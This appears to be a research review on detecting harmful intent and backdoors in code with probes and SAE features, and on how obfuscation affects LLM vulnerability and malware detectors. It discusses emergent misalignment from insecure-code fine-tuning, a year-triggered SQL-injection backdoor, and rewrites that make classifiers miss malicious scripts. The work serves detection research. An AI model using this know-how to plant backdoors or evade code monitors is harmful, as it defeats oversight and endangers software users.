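*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) proposes a probe that combines evidence from several parts of a text, so that one technical term cannot trigger an alarm. It calls the probe "intent-aware" and reports fewer false alarms on legitimate biology prompts. For code, the same design could connect the line that reads the passwords with the line that sends them away. The two lines together would be better evidence of functional danger than either alone, but a company's authorised security test might also contain both.

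### Models trained to write insecure code

Other experiments study the model as the author of the code. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate of these answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

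The control experiment kept the insecure code the same but changed the users' messages to ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the difference in outcome. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original explanation that the educational request accounts for the assistant's behaviour without any malicious intentions.

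This is consistent with the identical-text argument because the model also receives the users' messages, which differ. The experiment measures how training affects later answers, so it does not provide a way to detect intent in a piece of code.

Later results make the contrast less clear. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they added wording like that of the educational requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1, the educational framing seems to have tied the bad behaviour to a particular context rather than fully preventing it.

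Nadaf looked for the contrast at the very start of training, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each test question, he took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, and calculated

$$M = \log P(\text{misaligned answer}) - \log P(\text{aligned answer}), \qquad R = \nabla M \cdot u$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the first training update, whose entries are all 1 or −1, and $\nabla M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the model's weights. A positive $R$ means a tiny step in this direction makes the misaligned answer relatively more probable.

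$R$ was higher for the insecure data than for the educational data by $1.297 \times 10^6$ on average (95% confidence interval 0.710 to 1.877 million), and it was higher in 69% of the 75 groups of questions. The number is huge only because $u$ has an entry for every trainable weight. Relative to the effect that both datasets share, the difference is about 7%. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives a cosine similarity, which makes the comparison easier:

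| Data behind the first update | Cosine similarity with $\nabla M$ |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code, educational requests | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Ordinary helpful chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code, no longer matched to its tasks | 0.0317 |

Ordinary chat scores higher than insecure code, so the size of the score can't measure malice. Nadaf concludes only that, for the same code, the implied intent slightly changes the direction of the first update.

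After full training, the difference between the datasets did not appear in the model's answers. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. If anything, this is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. Misalignment was weak overall, and Nadaf tested only one model, so his results don't refute the original experiment. But they do show that the educational framing does not reliably prevent the effect.

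### The same words from a different speaker

Nadaf's method for finding the "persona subspace" is closer to probing. He had the frozen model generate a response. He then ran the model on that response twice, once after instructions describing a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance, and once after instructions describing a careful and helpful writer. The response had the same tokens both times, so any difference in its activations came from the description.

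He repeated this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and summarised the differences for each subject as four directions. The four sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap and random directions would give 0.00078. Most of the overlap was distinct from differences in writing style.

Removing these directions from the activations during fine-tuning on harmful advice reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Adding them to the original model raised the share from zero to as much as 45.4%. The directions therefore affect behaviour, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice. Nadaf can't tell whether he removed a tendency towards misalignment or the ability to play a bad character at all.

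This is the strongest evidence here that activations can represent something about an author beyond the text itself, but it has two limits as evidence about intent. The model learned about the writer from an explicit description, so a false description should change the activations in the same way. Recklessness also differs from malice, since a reckless author may not want to harm anyone. A test for code would remove the description and check whether programs by saboteurs score higher along these directions than equally dangerous programs by careless authors, though identical programs would get identical scores.

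### Detecting a trigger in the model that writes the code

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, to write injectable SQL when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe queries when it gave 2023. He then compared two kinds of SAE, both of which use activations from the original model and the fine-tuned one. A crosscoder receives the two activations side by side, whereas a Diff-SAE receives only the difference between them:

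$$\Delta h = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

If fine-tuning mainly adds a shift whenever the trigger is present, subtraction leaves that shift and removes much of what the models share. Kumar scored the best feature of each SAE by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false-positive rate. At the main layer he analysed, the Diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder no more than about 0.01. The Diff-SAE's feature was active on only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger (a recall of 0.25) and on none without it (a precision of 1.0).

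These figures are hard to interpret, as Kumar partly acknowledges. He counted a feature as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a feature with perfect precision could therefore reach only 25% recall and a score of 0.40. The Diff-SAE's feature may separate the other 375 triggered prompts just as well, but that can't be measured at this threshold.

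Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. Searching the prompts for "2024" would have found all 500, so the method's practical value depends on whether it can find an unknown trigger. The experiment doesn't show that it can, but it does show that the Diff-SAE isolates the effect of the fine-tuning far better than this type of crosscoder.

The feature detects a triggered state of the model, not a property of the SQL. The original model, which had no planted backdoor, already wrote injectable queries in 53% of cases, whatever the year. A finished query from that model could be identical to one from the triggered model. Someone who finds the query in a code repository has neither the prompt nor the two models, so they can't use this method to tell where it came from.

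### Concealment and the backdoor feature

The backdoor feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet is the best candidate for detecting something like an author's purpose, because it responds to discussions of backdoors and also to pictures of hidden cameras and of USB drives concealed in jewellery.

The feature may represent covert devices, regardless of what anyone wants to do with them. A shop owner may hide a camera to catch thieves, and a USB drive inside a necklace may be just a novelty. These examples share a hidden function but not harmful intent. If so, the feature could help find the `k7-maintenance` line, but it might respond equally to a harmless joke a programmer hid in a game.

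There is also a good case that the feature represents more than concealment. People rarely hide a camera by accident, so a concept of hidden devices already includes deliberate design, which distinguishes a planted backdoor from a careless flaw. Claude also has a separate feature for secrecy and discretion. When Templeton and colleagues amplified it, the model produced a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. If that feature covers secrecy in general, the backdoor feature may represent something narrower, such as gaining access to people or their data without their knowledge. Advertisements for keyloggers, which record what someone types, also activate the backdoor feature and fit this description.

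Even under this stronger interpretation, the feature would represent what backdoors are for. It wouldn't show that Claude can tell whether a particular author planted one. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

Researchers could test the interpretations by varying concealment and harm separately. For example, they could compare ransomware that openly announces itself, which is harmful but not hidden, with a secret discount code in a shop's own software, which is hidden but harmless. A feature for concealment should respond more to the discount code, and a feature for harmful purpose should respond more to the ransomware. They could also test a maintenance password that a developer forgot to remove. If a feature responded as strongly to that password as to one planted deliberately, it would still be useful for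 finding hidden access, but a person would have to investigate why the password was there.

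## What happens to the detectors when code is obfuscated

Obfuscation rewrites code so that it is harder to read but behaves the same. This makes it a strong test of what a detector tracks. If a detector responds to functional danger, its score should hardly move, because the rewritten program can do exactly the same harm. If it responds to surface cues, rewriting can remove them. Renaming is the simplest kind:

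```python
def f1(a, b):
    c = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + b + "'"
    return a.execute(c).fetchall()
```

A caller can still exploit the flawed lookup function after its names are changed. A detector that relied on words like `query` would fail on the renamed version, but one that counted quotation marks would still succeed. Passing a test that uses one kind of rewriting therefore rules out only the cues that this rewriting removes.

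*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts 19 obfuscation techniques into changes to layout, data flow and control flow. The table lists renaming separately, although the paper classifies it as a layout change.

| Rewriting | What changes | Cues it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Names of variables and functions | Descriptive words |
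| Layout | Comments, spacing, the choice between equivalent constructs | Explanations and personal style |
| Encoded data | The way constants and text appear in the source | Recognisable strings, such as SQL keywords |
| Altered control flow | The arrangement of branches, loops and calls | Nesting and visible checks |

The most drastic change to control flow is virtualisation, which turns a program into instructions for a small interpreter built into the new program.

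A detector can fail this test without having relied on cues, because the model may be unable to work out what the new code does, as a human expert might be. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives an example of how names can help. A model asked to predict the output of a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient` recognised the formula and used it, so it had less need to trace the code.

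The strongest models can still follow mildly obfuscated code. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate short programs into Python and ran the translations. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 92.9% of the plain programs and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. The programs came from a well-known set of 164 exercises, so the models may have recognised some of them. The study did not test whether the models could detect flaws.

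### Inside a model that classifies PowerShell scripts

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) is the main study of what happens inside a model when code is rewritten. It examines PowerShell, a scripting language for managing Windows computers that attackers also use, and compares the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a related model trained further on cybersecurity text.

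He matched 293 pairs of malicious and benign scripts. Both scripts in a pair contained the same kind of suspicious command, so its presence alone could not separate them. He kept only pairs that the models classified correctly and measured the decision margin, which is how far a model's score for "malicious" exceeds its score for "benign".

Patching the outputs of four heads in layer 12 of Foundation-Sec lowered the average margin from 4.71 to 0.89, about 81%, and changed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. Ablating the same heads lowered the margin by only 1.89, about 40%. Patching can have a larger effect because it brings in activations from another script as well as removing the original ones. The 81% drop also depends heavily on one download command, which accounts for 146 of the pairs. The margin fell by an average of 5.05 in those pairs, but only about 2.6 in the rest.

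Llama also relies on layer 12, though on a somewhat different and more diffuse set of heads. Fetterman concludes that security training reshaped a mechanism that was already there. However, both models come from the same Llama base model, and Foundation-Sec had its own instruction training, so differences between them could come from either the security training or the instruction training.

To test the models on rewritten code, Fetterman made 153 variants of malicious scripts that had already been classified correctly. The rewriting changed how commands appeared in the text, and he checked that each variant behaved like the original.

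| Measure | Foundation-Sec | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 74 ordinary pairs | 100% | 95.3% |
| Average margin on malicious scripts | 3.75 | 8.15 |
| Rewritten malicious scripts missed | 19 of 153 | 0 of 153 |

The security-tuned model was better on ordinary scripts but worse on rewritten ones. Fetterman attributes this to the model having learned to associate particular command names with malice. The accuracy test used a different prompt from the test that produced the 19 misses, so the results in the first and last rows were not obtained under identical conditions.

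The samples are also small. All 19 misses came from six narrow techniques, and the other 127 variants produced none. Foundation-Sec missed all four variants for four of these techniques, but a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate as low as 40%. Fetterman describes the results as priorities for further testing, not as estimates of how often evasion would succeed in practice.

Llama's perfect record may partly reflect a stronger tendency to answer "malicious". It got seven of 148 scripts wrong (95.3% accuracy), and Foundation-Sec's advantage there came from the benign ones. Every script in the rewriting test was malicious, so a model that flagged everything would also have a perfect record. Measuring how often Llama flags rewritten benign scripts would show how much of its advantage is real. Llama's larger margin also leaves more room for a score to fall before the verdict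 changes.

Changing the prompt did not reliably help Foundation-Sec. When Fetterman prompted it to judge a script's overall purpose instead of individual constructs, it stopped missing one group of variants but began to miss others. In one set of 43 variants, misses rose from 5 to 12.

### Evidence that survives inside the model

In the misses that Fetterman traced, the heads in layer 12 still carried evidence that the code was malicious. But the blocks of neurons added a competing signal, and by the start of layer 13 the total favoured "benign". He describes this as later computation reversing the heads' signal, though in one group of misses he traced the competing signal to neurons in layers 0 to 12, so much of it arose before the heads produced their output. Every component adds to the residual stream, so the total can change sign while the heads' contribution stays the same.

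This result is promising for probes. If the heads' outputs still distinguish malicious scripts after rewriting, a probe that reads those outputs could catch scripts that the model misclassifies as benign. Fetterman did not train such a probe, and he traced too few cases to show that it would work.

The linear probe he did train reads Llama's activation just before layer 13 and predicts how much each of the four heads contributes to the malicious direction. It does not predict whether a script is malicious, and its 206 training and test scripts were all malicious. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.87 with the measured contributions, which is not very surprising because the activation before layer 13 already includes what the heads in layer 12 added to it.

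Fetterman proposes using this probe to find command families that a model handles differently after fine-tuning. He combines it with a simpler test, which replaces the tokens of a suspicious command with a neutral average and checks how the margin changes. For one download command, the replacement lowered Llama's margin by 1.60 but raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13, so in that model the command's name had come to count against a malicious verdict. Foundation-Sec missed all four variants that hid the name.

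The test needs no rewritten scripts, so it takes little work to run before a model goes into use. But the command it flagged accounts for only 4 of the 19 misses. Another 13 involved a different family of commands, where the two models did not diverge in this way.

### How rewriting affects complete detectors

Most research on obfuscated code measures models' answers. Wiryadi cites tests in which trivial rewrites of the code changed the answers of GPT-4 and PaLM2 in 17% to 26% of cases. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance falls after renaming, reordering and reformatting.

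Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 15 models and 565 vulnerable files in four languages. A model succeeded if it named the right type of flaw. Rewriting made models miss flaws they had found before, but it also helped them find flaws they had missed. As shares of all tests, the two effects nearly cancel: in C, for example, 8.4% of results got worse and 7.1% got better. Dividing those shares by the number of flaws found or missed beforehand shows a much larger difference:

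| Language | Flaws found before rewriting | Found flaws then missed | Missed flaws then found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 18% | 19% |
| C++ | 19% | 48% | 8% |
| C | 15% | 58% | 8% |
| Python | 17% | 44% | 8% |

In the last three languages, after the code was rewritten, the models missed roughly half of the flaws they had found before. Some of this loss is probably due to instability in the models' predictions. If a model had found flaws in C purely by luck, it would miss 85% of them in any second version of the code, however readable.

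Virtualisation reduced detection the most. On C files from PrimeVul, it cut DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 29% to 5% and GPT-4o's from 16% to 3%. Mixing in a second programming language also had a strong effect. Milder changes sometimes helped. Removing comments raised DeepSeek-R1's rate to 35%, and changing the formatting raised Qwen2.5-14B's from 8% to 28%. Li and colleagues suggest such changes can remove misleading cues. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the code, so a rewrite that accidentally repaired a flaw or changed its type would also lower the scores.

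The results are very different when any report of a vulnerability counts as a success. By that measure, renaming raised Qwen2.5-14B's success rate on PrimeVul from 39% to 80%. Li and colleagues conclude that obfuscation does little harm to yes-or-no detection. But all the files were vulnerable, so a model could show the same improvement just by reporting vulnerabilities more often when it encounters strange names.

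In *LLMxCPG*, Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to classify extracts of C and C++ code that a program-analysis tool had selected as relevant to a possible flaw. They then applied four mild rewrites to the extracts. The table shows some of the results, including false-alarm rates on safe code, calculated from the reported scores.

| Dataset and rewriting | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
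|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, none | 95% | about 75% | 60% | 0.70 |
| SVEN, parameters renamed | 70% | about 58% | 56% | 0.61 |
| SVEN, unused code added | 63% | about 38% | 62% | 0.63 |
| PrimeVul, none | 45% | 0% | 73% | 0.62 |
| PrimeVul, code moved into a new function | 68% | about 33% | 68% | 0.68 |

Adding unused code to SVEN lowered F1 but slightly raised accuracy, because the detector flagged fewer samples, both vulnerable and safe. Moving PrimeVul's code into a new function raised F1 but lowered accuracy, because the detector flagged more of both. If the tests had included only vulnerable code, the first change would have looked like a serious failure and the second like a clear improvement. The PrimeVul test had only 80 samples, so small differences there mean little.

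On a third dataset, of programs written by language models, F1 stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Removing comments had no effect on any dataset because the extracts contained none. Lekssays and colleagues take the results as evidence of robustness, which fits the third dataset better than the other two. Because they rewrote the extracts rather than the original programs, the test does not show whether obfuscation would stop the tool from selecting the right code.

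More capable systems are still sensitive to rewriting. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, asked AI agents to find flaws in C and C++ projects and prove them by producing an input that crashes the program. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.3% of runs on the original code and 49.7% on average after six standard kinds of obfuscation. Renaming lowered its success rate to 23.3%. The rate rose to 66.7% after reformatting and 65.0% after replacing one kind of branch with another, but these gains may be only one or two extra successes.

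Changes modelled on ordinary software maintenance had a larger average effect than standard obfuscation, lowering success to 36.8%. In one real project, an agent found a flaw in one version but missed it in the next, after a developer had only moved some code into a helper function. When Zhu and colleagues told the agent which change they had made and let it clean up the code first, it recovered an average of 25.9 points for standard obfuscation but only 3.5 for the maintenance-style changes. The agent could evidently undo unusual-looking code more easily than an ordinary design that happened to hide the flaw.

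None of these studies tested a probe. An agent can fail because of its search strategy, budget or final decision, even if the model's activations still distinguish flawed code from safe code. A probe could also be more fragile than the model's verdict, because its weights are fixed and rewriting the code may move the activations outside the range it was trained on.

### Obfuscation as a false sign of malware

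A detector trained on malicious packages can also score well by recognising obfuscation, because malware authors use it to hide what their code does. But legitimate developers obfuscate code too, often to protect intellectual property. In *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026), a language model classified 72% of a set of real-world apps as obfuscated.

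*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes false alarms of this kind in detectors for npm, the main public repository of JavaScript packages. A model flagged one harmless package because it contained an encoded block of ordinary code. The paper also cites a finding by Wyss and colleagues that hidden code consistently triggered alarms even when it only printed a greeting.

The choice of benign examples can completely change how good such a detector looks. Suppose it does nothing except recognise obfuscation. If a share $a$ of the malicious programs and a share $b$ of the benign ones are obfuscated, then

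$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

A detector that recognizes only obfuscation has an AUROC of 0.875 when 80% of the malware and 5% of the benign code are obfuscated. If a researcher tries to make the test harder by obfuscating all the malware and none of the benign code, the AUROC rises to 1. It falls to 0.5 only when benign code is obfuscated as often as malware. A robustness test without obfuscated benign code can therefore give a high score to a detector that relies on the shortcut the test is meant to expose.

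*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) obfuscates 1,041 malicious and 1,019 benign Python packages with the same tool to test a detector built around a language model. Researchers could test probes on a set like this, although the benign packages should also perform operations similar to those in the malicious ones.

Obfuscation also makes code longer. In an example from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, a one-line program grew from 6 tokens to 790. The extra tokens can make both average and maximum pooling less reliable. Length can also stop a model from reading the code at all. Existing detectors analysed only 69% to 86% of 512 large package files.

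Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built a program that decodes and shortens files before a model reads them. It raised coverage to at least 98.8% and lowered the share of malware missed by up to 18.6 percentage points. Asking a language model to restore the code is less reliable. When Wen and colleagues had each model clean up the obfuscated programs before translating them, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. The cleanup fixed some failures but also broke programs that the model could already translate.

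### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of a linear probe, or of a detector built on SAE features, on obfuscated vulnerable or malicious code. The closest evidence is Fetterman's work on heads, which does not include such a detector.

The experiment would extend Wiryadi's comparison between a probe and the same model's verdict. A researcher would train two probes on unobfuscated code, one on vulnerable functions and their fixed versions, and the other on malicious packages and benign packages that perform similar operations. The researcher would also have to choose the layer, pooling and threshold using only unobfuscated code. Otherwise the probes could be tuned to the obfuscation before the test.

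The test set would contain plain and obfuscated versions of both dangerous and safe programs, with the same rewriting applied to each class. The researcher must report results separately for each kind of rewriting, because an average could hide a complete failure on one of them. The researcher must also check that the dangerous programs remain dangerous after rewriting. Zhu and colleagues did this for vulnerable code by running each project's own tests after rewriting it and confirming that a known input still triggered the flaw.

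Three AUROCs would then help to separate the explanations:

| What the probe tracks | Dangerous vs safe, both plain | Dangerous vs safe, both obfuscated | Obfuscated safe vs plain safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional danger | High | High | About 0.5 |
| A cue that rewriting removes | High | About 0.5 | Depends on the cue |
| Unusual-looking text | Can be high | About 0.5 | High |

The last column matters even for a probe trained only on plain code, because the probe may give high scores to any text unlike its safe examples. The researcher should also report false alarms at the original threshold, because comparing obfuscated programs only with each other would not reveal a uniform rise in their scores.

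A probe that tracks danger would also produce the second row's pattern if the model could no longer understand the obfuscated code. One partial check is to ask the model to predict the obfuscated programs' output. Another is to train a new probe on part of the obfuscated set and see whether it succeeds on unseen projects where the old one failed.

Researchers who use SAE features should also measure how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations from obfuscated code. The SAE learns its dictionary mostly from ordinary text, so a security feature could fail to activate because the SAE represents unfamiliar tokens poorly, even if the language model's activations still encode the danger.

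A test would have to score the model's verdicts and a word-count classifier on the same programs. Renaming identifiers should sharply reduce the word-count classifier's accuracy. If the probe's accuracy fell just as much, its advantage on plain code would be little evidence that it detects danger. The most informative cases would be scripts that the model labels "malicious" before rewriting and "benign" afterward. Fetterman's results suggest that a probe on the attention heads in layer 12 might still flag such scripts, but it would also have to label benign scripts correctly after the same rewriting.
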